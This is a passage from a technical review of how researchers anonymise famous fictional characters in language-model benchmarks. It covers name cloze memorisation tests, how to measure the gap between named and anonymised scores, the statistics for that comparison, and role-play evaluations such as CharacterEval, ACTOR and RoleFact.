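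Using several sets of names helps with all of these problems. In one of their tasks, Peleg and colleagues made five anonymised versions of each question and averaged over them. Each version took all its replacements from the same position in the lists, so its people and places stayed consistent. They also mention that a model may split a pseudonym into different tokens from the original name, which alone can change the model's internal numbers. Averaging reduces this problem too.

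### Clues that survive the replacement

The other people in a profile are the most obvious clue to who the character is. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* called Harry Potter the "anonymous character" but kept the names of his friends Ron and Hermione, which would be enough for most models to identify him.

Nicknames are easier to overlook than names. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, the phrase "you-know-who" gave away the renamed Voldemort. Software that looks for names would probably miss this phrase because it is made of ordinary words. It may not have been the only clue, since the plot was intact and the researchers mention renaming only "many" of the characters. The list in step 1 therefore has to cover descriptions as well as names.

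The plot alone can reveal who a character is. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reprints an anonymised news item from the 2015 reading tests. In it, a producer decides not to press charges against the host of one of the world's most-watched television shows, whom the broadcaster had dropped after an internal investigation into an attack on the producer. Markers replace every name, but a reader who remembers the affair can fill them all in. Shuffling the markers prevents a model from learning about "ent212", but the model can still recognise an event from its pretraining data.

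Dialogue has the same weakness. In an anonymised example from Chen and colleagues, "ENTITY90" wants everyone to stay in and play a *Lord of the Rings* version of the board game Risk, and points out that a game can easily take eight hours. Fans of *The Big Bang Theory* will recognise Sheldon. A catchphrase would be even easier to recognise, but a researcher can usually delete it without losing anything the question needs. A character's manner of speaking is harder to remove, especially in role-play, where it may be what the test measures.

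Replacing names therefore cannot guarantee that a famous character stays anonymous. A practical response is to record whether each model could identify the source of each item, and to report results separately for the items whose source it could not identify.

### Name cloze

A model can also identify a novel from its exact wording, as the name cloze test shows. Chang, Soni and colleagues designed the test in *Speak, Memory* (2023) to find out which books OpenAI's models had memorised. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. In the prompt, they gave two solved examples, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required a guess even if it was unsure. They used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020.

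Guessing the missing name is nearly impossible without knowing the book. One of the researchers tried it using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 gave the right name for 76% of the passages from the first Harry Potter book and 98% of those from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. ChatGPT was right for 43% and 82%.

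Those passages had no companions, places or invented names that could identify them, apart from any invented terms that the name-finding software missed. Some models will therefore probably recognise a scene copied from a famous novel even if a researcher replaces the names. Rewriting the scene removes the original wording as a clue, but the plot remains.

Name cloze is also useful for choosing which characters to test. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 23.5% for science fiction and fantasy, compared with 2.9% for both romance and mystery and crime, and 2.0% for English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. GPT-4 also tended to score higher on books with more text on the open web. The correlation between its accuracy and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. A set of characters drawn mainly from fantasy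 bestsellers will therefore include many that the models have memorised unusually well.

When a model guessed wrongly about a passage from some other book, it was more likely to offer a name associated with the books it had memorised best than one associated with the books it had memorised least. The log ratio was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4, or nearly four to one if the logarithms are natural. An anonymised test should count names from unrelated memorised books separately, because the name "Hermione" in an answer does not prove that the model recognised the source of the passage.

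A low name cloze score doesn't show that a character is safe to use, because the test measures memory for passages, not for facts about the character. A model can also recognise the book and still pick the wrong person. For a profile written in new words, asking the model who the character is and running a closed-book test are more relevant.

### An assistant benchmark built from sitcom characters

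The October 2026 benchmark *Why Bother Me Again?* is an unusually thorough attempt to hide who fictional characters are and then check the result. It tests whether a personal assistant can learn how a user likes to be helped, for example whether the user wants short answers or wants to approve messages before they go out. The assistant works with each simulated user through 99 sessions covering four months. It must then choose the user's 28 settings, with each preference having one setting for work and one for personal life.

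To build the four users, the researchers had a language model go through transcripts of the first three seasons of *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* and propose a setting for each preference, citing scenes as evidence. People then reviewed the results. The model proposed 87 of the 112 final settings, and the researchers chose the other 25.

A model that recognised one of these characters could guess the settings from memorised facts about the show instead of learning them from the sessions. To prevent this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the part of each user's profile that covers work, home, relationships, routines and hobbies. Claude proposed a replacement for every named person, workplace, city and other place, keeping each person's role and how close they were to the user. The researchers reviewed and edited the replacements, then applied them with a script. The script also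 replaced the character's own name with a label such as "User A", deleted the show's name, and removed catchphrases from the description of how the user speaks.

Another script then searched the finished files for anything left over, including each separate word of every original name. It also checked that no two users shared an invented person or institution and that one user's original names did not appear in another user's world. The files for all four users passed without an error.

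The researchers next checked whether the anonymised users still behaved like the named characters. They wrote 14 messages from an assistant, each going against four of a user's preferences, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reply both as the named character and as the anonymised user. Reading the replies side by side, they judged that both versions responded as the same kind of person for all 14 messages. This is a fairly loose standard, and the judgement would have been more convincing if the readers had not known which version wrote each reply.

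Finally, the researchers tested whether anonymising the profiles had removed the shortcut. They asked four models to predict all 28 settings for each user three times, with reasoning turned off. Given the character's name, the show and the original profile, the models were right 53.2% of the time. With the anonymised profile, their accuracy fell to 46.4%, about the same as with no information. The original identity gave the highest accuracy for all four users. The anonymised profile did slightly better than no information for two users and slightly worse for the other two.

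The advantage of 6.8 percentage points is small, but enough to distort this benchmark. In the main experiment, assistants with no memory of earlier sessions chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, and the best memory system raised this to 59.2%. If the names had stayed in, recognising the characters could have raised scores by about two-thirds as much.

But the check has two gaps. First, reasoning was turned off, so the models had little opportunity to work out who a user was from scattered clues. In the main experiment, each model reasoned at its default level. Second, the profiles in the check left out personality and manner of speech. The simulated users keep both, and the assistant reads their messages throughout the 99 sessions. A user who talks like a well-known sitcom character may be recognisable even with a new job, new friends and no catchphrases. The researchers could test this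 by showing the models a sample of each user's messages and asking which television character wrote them.

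## What a gap between named and anonymised scores can show

The *name effect* is the score on the named version of a test minus the score on the anonymised version. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly about Harry Potter and 82% about the same boy under the name "Alex Ryden", the name effect is 8 percentage points. When the prompt contains only canonical facts, those 8 points are closer to a measure of how much memory helps the model than of how much it harms it.

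### What the sign means

A positive name effect means that the model did better with the original names. If the profile agrees with the novels, anything the model correctly remembers about Harry either repeats the profile or fills a gap in it, so memory most likely helped. For example, the model may have missed the line about Gryffindor but still given Harry's house from memory. The result doesn't show how the model would have answered if the profile had put him in Ravenclaw. None of these questions contains a conflict between the profile and the novels, so a model that follows the prompt in every conflict could show the same 8-point effect.

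A negative name effect means that the names lowered the score, which can happen even with canonical facts. If a question is about what Harry knows halfway through the first book, a model that remembers the seventh may credit him with knowledge he doesn't have yet. An effect of zero could mean that memory made no difference, or that it helped on some questions and hurt on others.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether financial headlines were good or bad news for a company and simulated trades based on its answers. They then repeated the test with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company's name and products. Memorised facts could give the model an unfair advantage, because its training data might include what happened to the share price next. They could also mislead it, for example if training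 data about Google doing well in 2019 led it to label the mere announcement of an earnings date good news.

For headlines from the model's training period, the anonymised versions earned higher returns than the originals, especially for large companies. Knowledge of the future could only have raised returns on the original headlines, so Glasserman and Lin concluded that misleading general knowledge had lowered them by more. This inference depended on knowing the direction of one of the two influences in advance. Memorised facts about a fictional character can raise or lower a score, so the same reasoning cannot separate the influences behind a single gap.

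### Four scores instead of two

To test whether a model's memory overrides the prompt, a researcher needs questions whose memorised answer is wrong. The simplest design uses four versions of each question, combining original or replaced names with canonical or altered facts. All figures in this example are invented.

| Answers that agree with the prompt (%) | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
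| Canonical facts | 90 | 82 |
| Altered facts | 70 | 80 |

In the second row, an answer is right if it matches the altered profile. Scoring with the original answer key would give the model credit for ignoring that profile.

The *benefit of recall* is how much the original names raise the score when the facts are canonical, here 90 − 82 = 8 points. The *harm from distraction* is how much the names lower the score when the facts are altered, here 80 − 70 = 10 points.

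Both figures need a correction, because new names can make a text harder to follow even if the model has no memories to lose. To measure this, the researcher takes newly invented characters, replaces their names in the same way, and compares the scores before and after. Suppose the score falls by 2 points. Then

$$\text{corrected benefit} = (N_{\text{canonical}} - A_{\text{canonical}}) - r = 8 - 2 = 6$$

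$$\text{corrected cost} = (A_{\text{altered}} - N_{\text{altered}}) + r = 10 + 2 = 12$$

where $N$ is a score with the original names, $A$ a score with replaced names, and $r$ the cost of renaming. The correction has opposite signs because renaming lowered both anonymised scores. Without that damage they would have been 84 and 82, which brings the canonical pair closer together and moves the altered pair further apart. The calculation assumes that renaming does equal harm in both rows.

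Only 12 points of the 20-point drop between the two scores with original names (90 and 70) are due to distraction. Another 6 are lost help from memory, and the remaining 2 arise because the altered facts were slightly harder even for a model with no memory of the character (82 instead of 84). The 31-point drop that Sun and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 comes from a similar comparison, between passages that agree with memory and passages that contradict it, so some of it may also be lost help.

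Even a corrected gap of 12 points doesn't prove that the wrong answers came from memory, since a familiar name next to an unexpected fact might cause other kinds of errors. The *share of answers that revert to canon* is more direct evidence. It is the percentage of answers to altered-fact questions that give the canonical fact.

| Altered-fact answers (%) | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
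| Follow the prompt | 70 | 80 |
| Revert to canon | 16 | 4 |
| Give some other answer | 14 | 16 |

Here the original names raise the share of answers that revert by 12 points, which matches the corrected drop in accuracy, so memory accounts for the whole drop. The 4% in the anonymised column is the baseline. In those cases the model may have recognised Harry, or guessed "green" when asked about his eyes. The baseline can be much higher in a multiple-choice test, because a model that picks a wrong option at random will often hit the canonical one. It's also important to say whether the percentage is a share of all answers or only of the wrong ones. With the original names, those figures are 16% and 53%.

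*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, with short Wikipedia texts instead of stories. It included 1,200 questions about 100 texts, and ten versions of each text with invented names, numbers and dates. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions. As with canonical profiles, the real versions agreed with what the models had memorised, so the gap looks like a benefit of recall.

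They also kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, creating altered facts about familiar subjects. For the four models they tested this way, the rate at which wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the original fact was only 2.0% to 3.2%. But that rate is an average over questions, and a question with no wrong answers counts as zero. If a model makes few mistakes, the share of its wrong answers that match the original fact could be much higher.

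A low share can also mean that the model never knew the canonical fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by giving each model 2,146 prompts with no conflicting text. Some small models could rarely name a book's author or a company's founder. If such a model never reverts to the real author, that is poor evidence that it follows the prompt. In a test with characters, the researcher should therefore run a closed-book test with the original name first, then measure the effect of distraction using only the facts the model got right.

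### Other explanations for a gap

The correction for renaming also covers the damage from odd placeholders, as long as the invented characters get the same kind of placeholder. But different sets of natural pseudonyms can also give different results. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used two sets for 508 questions about the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.8% with the original names, 56.7% with one set and 59.8% with the other, so its name effect is 5.1 or 2.0 points, depending on the set. With only one set, researchers can't tell how much of the result comes from the choice of pseudonyms, so it is better to use several sets and report each result along with the average.

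Replacing a name can also remove clues to gender or nationality. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these clues can influence a model independently of any facts it knows. If the profile never mentions Hermione's gender, replacing her name with "Character B" removes a fact the prompt supplied as well as the memorised ones. Writing the missing detail into both versions, or choosing a pseudonym that implies it, solves this. Questions about the name itself have to be removed. Kang and colleagues dropped 17 of their 525 candidate questions because they depended on a name or had unresolvable problems.

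Finance researchers have used recent documents to try to tell whether anonymisation lowers scores by removing useful information or by preventing the model from recalling memorised facts. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to read transcripts of company conference calls and judge how likely a credit-rating downgrade was. The calls and any downgrades came after the end of the model's training data, so it could not have memorised what happened. The original transcripts still predicted downgrades better than the anonymised ones, so Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to information that anonymisation destroyed.

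Their control rules out memory of the outcome, but the model may still draw on what it memorised about the company. In their example, a plan to lay off 10,000 employees is a bad sign at a failing retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology company. A model that can identify the company may well have learned about its situation in training. A new chapter about Harry Potter would have the same weakness as a control, because the training data would still contain facts about Harry even though the events were new. Newly invented characters avoid this problem.

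The grader is another possible source of error. A language model grading the answers may recognise Harry and reject "Ravenclaw" even though the answer key requires it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models used as graders often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with what they have memorised. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o when they examined cases in which it disagreed with human graders, and they warn that newer models may be worse. Such mistakes occur mainly when the facts are altered but the original names are kept, so their effect on the scores looks the same as that of distraction, even if the tested model made no errors.

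Grading short answers with a script that compares strings avoids the problem. If only a language model can grade the answers, it should see replaced names in all four versions, and people should check a sample of its grades. Tighidet and colleagues used a model to grade only the answers that did not match the key exactly. Its grades matched a human's on all 200 answers in a sample.

Incomplete anonymisation has the opposite effect and makes memory look less important than it is. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), which replaced names throughout a training corpus, reports that its software missed 10 to 13% of mentions. Some descriptions also identified people, such as a reference to the 44th president of the world's most powerful country.

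If a model recognises the character in a quarter of the anonymised items and answers those as if the name were still there, a true gain of 8 points from the name would appear as 6, and a true loss of 12 as 9. A small name effect may therefore mean only that the replacement failed to hide the character. Reporting the unrecognised items separately shows whether this happened. But the model may also know least about the characters it doesn't recognise, which could be why the name effect is smaller for those items.

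### Small samples and paired comparisons

A gap of 8 points can also arise by chance. Suppose the invented scores of 90% and 82% come from 200 questions, with 180 right answers in the named version and 164 in the anonymised one. The best way to analyse them is to compare each named question with its own anonymised version. Perhaps 22 answers changed from right to wrong after renaming, 6 changed from wrong to right, and 172 stayed the same, for a net loss of 16 right answers, or 8 points.

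A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. For this paired comparison, the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the researcher treated the two versions as unrelated sets of questions, it would run from about 1 to 15, because some questions are harder than others and that variation would count as noise. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the paired interval would run from about −2 to 18, so the study could not rule out an effect of zero.

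Ten questions about Harry also provide less information than one question about each of ten characters. If a model has memorised an unusual amount about Harry, all ten results will shift in the same direction. Tighidet and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping whole documents. They drew documents at random from their collection, allowing repeats and keeping each document's questions together, then recalculated the effect. They did this many times to see how much the effect varied. In a role-play test, the researcher would resample characters in the same way, or entire works if several characters come from one novel.

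Comparing results question by question shows changes that an average hides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 5.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when their names, numbers and dates were replaced with invented ones. It had failed the original version of 2.1% of the questions it answered correctly with invented details, so familiarity helped overall, but not on every question.

The drop in score from renaming is also an estimate, so its uncertainty carries over to the corrected benefit and the corrected harm. If a researcher estimates the drop from only 50 questions about invented characters, the margin of error could easily be larger than the 2-point correction.

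### How much renaming costs

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how scores on general tests change when software removes the names. They were interested in privacy, because companies often remove personal details from a text before sending it to a model. They gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 tests, with numbered labels replacing the names of people, places and organisations, and other identifying details. Before scoring, they put the original names back into the answers. The table gives average scores out of 100. RGB is a test in which the model answers from retrieved documents.

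| Model | Original text | Anonymised text | Fall | Fall without RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 63.0 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.0 | 45.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Teuken 7B | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Stronger models lost more points, which Deußer and colleagues take as a sign that they rely more on specific names. But a model that starts at 28 has fewer points to lose, and as a share of the original score, the drops are similar, between 8% and 11%. For the two strongest models, more than half of the drop comes from RGB alone, where GPT-4o mini fell from 80 to 32. Since RGB supplies documents to answer from, losing the use of memorised facts is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Its texts mention 35 different names and other details on average, and a model can easily confuse them once they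 are replaced with labels.

These falls in score don't measure how much memory helps, because anonymising also made some questions impossible to answer. In a question about what happens in a solar eclipse, the software replaced both "Earth" and "Sun". The right answer then said that the Moon blocks one numbered location from another, and nothing in the question identified either location. Such damage can also raise a score by accident. In a medical question, labels replaced three of the four options, and GPT-4o mini, which had got the original wrong, was marked correct for picking the only option still readable.

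The most useful result for tests with characters comes from MuSR, a reasoning test built on machine-written stories about invented people. A model has little to remember about these people, so changes in the score after anonymisation should come mostly from the labels. The changes ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 3 across the five models. The stories mention names often but use only about nine different ones on average, which makes them closer to a typical character profile than RGB is.

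Scores were lower when the anonymised text didn't keep the characters distinct. GPT-4o mini scored 70 on MuSR with numbered labels, 58 when every name of the same type became the same general label, and 52 when the software blanked the names out. Telling the model that the text was anonymised and that some context might be missing made no noticeable difference on any of the three tests where Deußer and colleagues tried it. Adding such a note to the prompt is therefore unlikely to replace the correction for renaming.

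TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the exception to the general decline, with four models improving by 1 to 8 points after anonymisation. GPT-4o mini fell from 61 to 60, a change too small to mean much with 500 questions. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in the questions trigger false associations the model has memorised. That would be harmful recall, but not prior distraction in the strict sense, because the questions don't give the model a fact to follow.

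Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran a check closer to role-play in *PersonaArena*. They built 1,000 character profiles from the posts of ordinary bloggers, replacing names, addresses and other private details with random substitutes. A model is unlikely to have memorised much about any of these people, so comparing original and anonymised profiles mostly measures how much renaming itself lowers scores. They ran 50 pairs of original and anonymised profiles through their full role-play test, in which other language models score the performance.

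| Model | Original profile | Anonymised profile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.046 | 4.018 | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.901 | 3.982 | +0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.817 | 3.772 | −0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 3.725 | 3.769 | +0.044 |

Two models' scores rose and two fell, by 0.03 to 0.08 points. In the main experiment, the same four models' average scores had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14, so changes of this size could easily be noise. Ten people also compared 20 pairs of profiles and picked the profile in each pair that they thought better matched the blogger. They chose the anonymised profile 106 times out of 200, about what chance would give.

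Replacing unknown names with natural substitutes therefore seems to lower role-play scores only slightly. But small shifts can matter when models' scores are close. GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-32B shrank from 0.145 to 0.036 points after anonymisation, and Mistral's lead over Phi-4 almost vanished, although the order of the four stayed the same. A study that ranks models by their name effects would need to know how much renaming itself lowers each model's score, because an average across models could hide differences as large as the ones the study is trying to measure.

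## How much names matter in role-play

In role-play, a language model speaks or makes decisions as a character described in the prompt, such as a chat companion or a video game character. When researchers hide a famous character's name, the model usually plays the part almost as well as before. In the most direct test, average scores for staying in character changed by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. But a 2024 study that counted factual claims found a much larger fall, of 16 percentage points.

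### How researchers score a performance

A typical prompt contains a character profile, some earlier dialogue or a scene, and a question from another character. Suppose Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about his behaviour in a flying lesson. The model has to get the events right and sound like Malfoy, and many different replies could do both.

Role-play replies have no single right answer, so researchers score them in different ways. Some use a model trained to grade qualities such as accuracy and manner of speech. Others ask a language model which of two replies is better, or check each factual claim against the script. Researchers can also replace the open question with a multiple-choice one about what the character does next. Memorised facts can raise all of these scores, but they should matter most when the score depends on checking factual claims.

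No role-play study seems to use the term "prior distraction" when comparing named and anonymised characters. Researchers write about character recognition, parametric knowledge or hallucination instead. The main studies that hid names kept the canonical facts and did not use the four-version design described earlier, so the differences they found between named and anonymised characters mostly reflect the benefit of recall.

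### Removing one name

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, by Ji-Lun Peng and Yun-Nung Chen, is the most direct test of how much names matter. They ran three models on two existing benchmarks, first with the original prompts and then with the name of the character being played replaced by "anonymous character". They put the name back into the replies before scoring them.

The CharacterEval benchmark has 8,032 questions in Chinese about 77 characters. A scoring model trained by the benchmark's makers rates each reply from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. Peng and Chen focused on the five that measure how well the model stays in character. Three of these cover how much knowledge the reply shows, how accurate that knowledge is and whether the model invents things. The other two cover behaviour and manner of speech. The table gives the average of the five scores.

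| Model | Original name | Placeholder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |

Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically significant, and it was about 2% of the scale's range. Peng and Chen still conclude that anonymising characters worsens performance and that names had been masking the models' true ability.

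The full results partly support the conclusion. Across the 12 qualities and three models, 31 of the 36 scores were lower with the placeholder, but the qualities overlap, so the scores are far from independent. Only five of the drops were significant, all for GPT-4o, and Llama's three knowledge scores rose slightly. The conclusion therefore holds for GPT-4o, while the results for the other two models are consistent with a very small effect or none.

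GPT-4o's losses are also surprising if the name mainly helps the model recall facts. Its behaviour score fell most, from 2.839 to 2.607. Its scores for manner of speech, variety of expression, communication skills and consistency in conversation also fell significantly. Its three knowledge scores each fell by only about 0.05, which was not significant. The profile and dialogue may already have contained most of the facts the model needed.

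Two features of the design could have distorted the results in opposite directions. The first is the placeholder, which may have lowered the scores by an amount that can't be measured without a set of invented characters. When Shi, Lian and colleagues gave unknown bloggers new names in *PersonaArena*, scores moved by 0.03 to 0.08 points, more than Gemini's or Llama's change here. Natural pseudonyms made no statistically detectable difference to naturalness or faithfulness to the character's memories in the role-play part of *STAGE* (2026), a benchmark built from screenplays.

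On the other hand, the models could often have identified the character they were playing, which would make the name look less important than it is. The anonymisation removed only the played character's name, so an anonymous Harry still had friends called Ron and Hermione. In a published sample, the question to Malfoy mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor, and the model playing him anonymously replies with a story about Longbottom's Remembrall and uses a wizarding slur. Those details may have come from the profile or from memory, but a model that learned the novels in training could easily identify the speaker. Peng and Chen acknowledge that other characters' names, nicknames and well-known traits can all reveal who a character is.

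### Judges that reward knowledge

The other benchmark Peng and Chen used, RoleAgentBench, covers 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. They used 1,005 of its general questions and 462 summarising tasks. GPT-4o mini compared the named and anonymised replies twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a reply won only if GPT-4o mini chose it both times. Replies written with the original name won more often than the anonymised ones.

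The judge's instructions help to explain this result. They included the character's name and profile, and the criteria favoured the more distinctive way of speaking and the reply with more knowledge and memories of the role, "the richer, the better". The judge assessed that knowledge against the benchmark's own reference answer, so a model that remembered the script had an advantage whenever the profile left out a detail in the reference answer. Such a reply may well be better for a fan who wants to chat with Malfoy, but the win doesn't show that the model used its profile better.

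No human judges in this study compared named replies with anonymised ones. Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series well judged some replies, all from anonymised prompts, to assess the effect of adding a personality description.

### What a personality type can replace

Peng and Chen tested whether a description of the character's personality could make up for the missing name. They added a four-letter Myers–Briggs type, such as INTJ, and an explanation of the categories. The type came from a questionnaire that the model answered in character, an interview that another model assessed, or a website where fans vote on characters' personalities.

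They tested this on the 43 CharacterEval characters whose types were on the website. With a type from the questionnaire, GPT-4o's average for staying in character rose from 2.801 to 2.975. That gain of 0.174 is nearly twice the model's loss when a placeholder replaced the name, although the loss was measured on all 77 characters. Gemini's average rose only from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama's fell from 2.898 to 2.887.

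The same pattern appeared on RoleAgentBench's general questions. For Gemini, replies with a self-reported personality beat replies without one in 42.8% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. The corresponding figures were 34.7% and 24.8% for GPT-4o, and 20.1% and 19.3% for Llama. The remaining comparisons were ties.

When the model fills in the questionnaire itself, it works out the personality type from the same anonymised prompt, so the gain cannot come from extra facts about the character. GPT-4o improved most on behaviour, from 2.541 to 3.337, and variety of expression, from 2.020 to 2.938. Peng and Chen also noticed that replies generated with a personality type conveyed more emotion and included physical actions.

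In the Malfoy sample, the character begins by scoffing under his own name, answers without any stage direction when anonymised, and scoffs and crosses his arms when a personality type is added. A famous name may therefore work partly as a cue to perform more theatrically. Giving characters randomly chosen personality types would test this. If the wrong type raised scores as much as the right one, the benefit would have little to do with the character.

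### Choosing what a character does next

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty of judging style. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR*, wrote 17,560 of them about characters from 143 literary works. The model being tested reads a profile, a record of what the character has done so far, and the current scene. It then picks the character's next action from four options, so guessing would score 25%. One option is what happens in the book. A language model wrote the other three to suit the situation but not the character. The prompt replaces names with labels such as "Character 1" and leaves out the title.

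The researchers also trained three of the models on more than 270,000 examples from 115 of the works. In each example, the model learned to prefer the character's real action to an invented one. The table gives the percentage of right answers with names and titles hidden.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.34 | 80.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.96 | 86.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.15 | 78.04 |

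Supplying the title and the characters' names raised accuracy for every model. The three trained models gained only 0.51 to 1.82 percentage points, so even the best of them stayed below 88%. Models without this training gained more. These gains come from recall, because the canonical action is always the right answer.

Gao and colleagues take the smaller gains as a sign that the trained models rely on the supplied information instead of memory. That is plausible, but the gains may also be smaller because the trained models made fewer mistakes to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The models had also seen the first 80% of each character's actions in the 115 training works, so they may have learned about these characters under their labels. The 28 works kept out of training would give a cleaner comparison of scores with and without names.

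The labels also leave many characters recognisable. One question describes a cold, solitary man who despised Christmas and the poor, then vowed to honour Christmas all year and is now waiting for his late clerk. Anyone who knows *A Christmas Carol* will recognise Ebenezer Scrooge. Another describes a young law student who is heir to a baronet with three daughters, which matches Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Such recognition would shrink the measured gain.

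But recognising Scrooge would not necessarily have helped. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the option in which he punishes the clerk, although the profile described his change of heart and in the book he raises the clerk's salary. The model may have given too much weight to the profile's account of his earlier character. Or it may have recognised Scrooge and followed his popular image as a miser, which would be a case of memory overriding the prompt. Asking the same question about an unfamiliar story with the same change of heart would help separate the two explanations.

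### Famous characters and invented ones

Researchers can also compare famous characters with invented ones that are in no model's training data, instead of hiding names. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a study later retitled *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, did this with 211 characters. Every character's profile had the same 38 fields, on topics such as personality, relationships, goals and abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the famous characters' profiles from fan wikis and the invented characters' from machine-written stories.

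Five models played the characters in two tests, and GPT-4o graded both. In one, the model answered separate interview questions, with scores out of 5. In the other, three characters acted out a scene together over 18 turns, with scores out of 100. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Interview, famous | Interview, invented | Scene, famous | Scene, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.55 | 4.43 | 37.33 | 38.12 |
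| Qwen3-235B | 4.63 | 4.45 | 39.11 | 39.91 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.55 | 4.48 | 13.99 | 23.45 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 4.52 | 4.47 | 34.65 | 37.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.59 | 4.54 | 51.20 | 51.27 |

In interviews, all five models scored slightly higher with famous characters than with invented ones, by 0.05 to 0.18 points, and every difference was statistically significant. In the longer scenes, average scores were higher for the invented characters, but the difference was significant only for the two GPT-oss models. GPT-oss-20B's very low scores suggest that it had trouble with the scene test itself, so its large gap may have little to do with fame.

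Jun and colleagues also varied the length of the scenes from 6 to 24 turns with three of the models. The famous characters' scores fell relative to those of the invented ones as the scenes grew longer, which is why the title includes "Fame Fades". On their account, memorised knowledge gives famous characters an advantage at first, but the model increasingly follows what the characters have already said. The later version of the study describes the effect of familiarity as negligible. The two descriptions are compatible, because a lead of 0.05 points can be statistically reliable and still be too small for a user to notice.

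Even that small lead may not be entirely due to memory, since the two groups contain different characters. GPT-4o classified 56% of the famous characters as positive, compared with 44% of the invented ones, and the study found that models are worse at playing characters with bad morals or hostile relationships. The famous characters also had longer profiles, with an average of 772 words against 653. The grader may also have preferred replies that matched its memory of a famous character. Comparing the same character under its original name and a replacement would remove the differences in character and profile length, and showing the grader only replacement names would reduce any such preference.

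### When researchers count the facts

The fall of 16 percentage points comes from Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*. They built 72,000 interview tasks for more than 2,000 characters from film and play scripts. They had a language model split each reply into separate factual claims, and defined the fact score as the share of those claims that had support.

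A quarter of the tasks are designed to trick the model into talking about a story its character isn't from. One asks Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek* influenced him. Given a basic role-play prompt, GPT-3.5 answered that Spock had been a wise mentor.

The researchers' own method, RoleFact, adds a checking stage. The model drafts a reply using the profile and relevant scenes from the script, then breaks the draft into claims. It keeps any claim that the scenes support. For each remaining claim, the model judges several times whether it fits the story, and keeps it if the answer is yes in at least 60% of the attempts, a threshold the researchers chose. The method therefore allows memorised facts into a reply when the model is fairly consistent about them.

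To find out what each source contributed, they removed one at a time and ran GPT-3.5 on the trick questions again.

| Version of the method | Fact score | Supported facts per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| Anonymised prompts | 0.56 | 3.3 |
| No scenes from the script | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| No profile | 0.64 | 2.9 |

Anonymising the prompts lowered the fact score more than removing the scenes or the profile. Sadeq and colleagues conclude that memory supplies the largest share of the facts. Memory clearly mattered a great deal to this system, but some of the fall may come from the test itself. RoleFact's checking stage normally gives the model the title of the story to check a claim against, so it would work less well if anonymisation removed that title. The trick questions also depend on the character's identity, because a model playing an unnamed warrior has less reason than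 one playing Anakin to object that Spock belongs to a different story.

Banning memorised facts altogether improved the fact score on the trick questions, but less than RoleFact did. The score was 0.65 when the researchers had GPT-3.5 remove everything that the retrieved scenes didn't support, compared with 0.61 for the basic prompt and 0.72 for RoleFact. Replies also became less informative, with an average of 2.8 supported facts compared with 3.8 for the basic prompt.

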